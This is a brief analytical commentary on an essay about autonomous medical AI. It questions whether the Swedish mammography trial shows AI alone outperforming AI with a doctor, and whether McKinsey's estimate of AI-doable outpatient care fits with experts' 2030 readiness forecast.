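Whyte's second point doesn't answer the essay's argument. If AI alone does better than AI with a doctor, requiring a doctor to govern the care needs a justification other than accuracy, such as accountability or patients' trust. Those may be good enough reasons, but the requirement would still lead to more wrong diagnoses. The Swedish mammography trial doesn't show whether AI alone is more accurate than AI with a doctor, because no group of women had their images read by AI alone.

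Emanuel and his co-authors expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. If McKinsey's figure covers only care that AI can complete alone, the firm believes AI can already do about a fifth of outpatient care, about four years before even these advocates expect it to be ready for use. Both views could be right, since AI can be able to do a task years before it is ready for real-world use, but the gap makes it somewhat more likely that McKinsey was counting assisted work.
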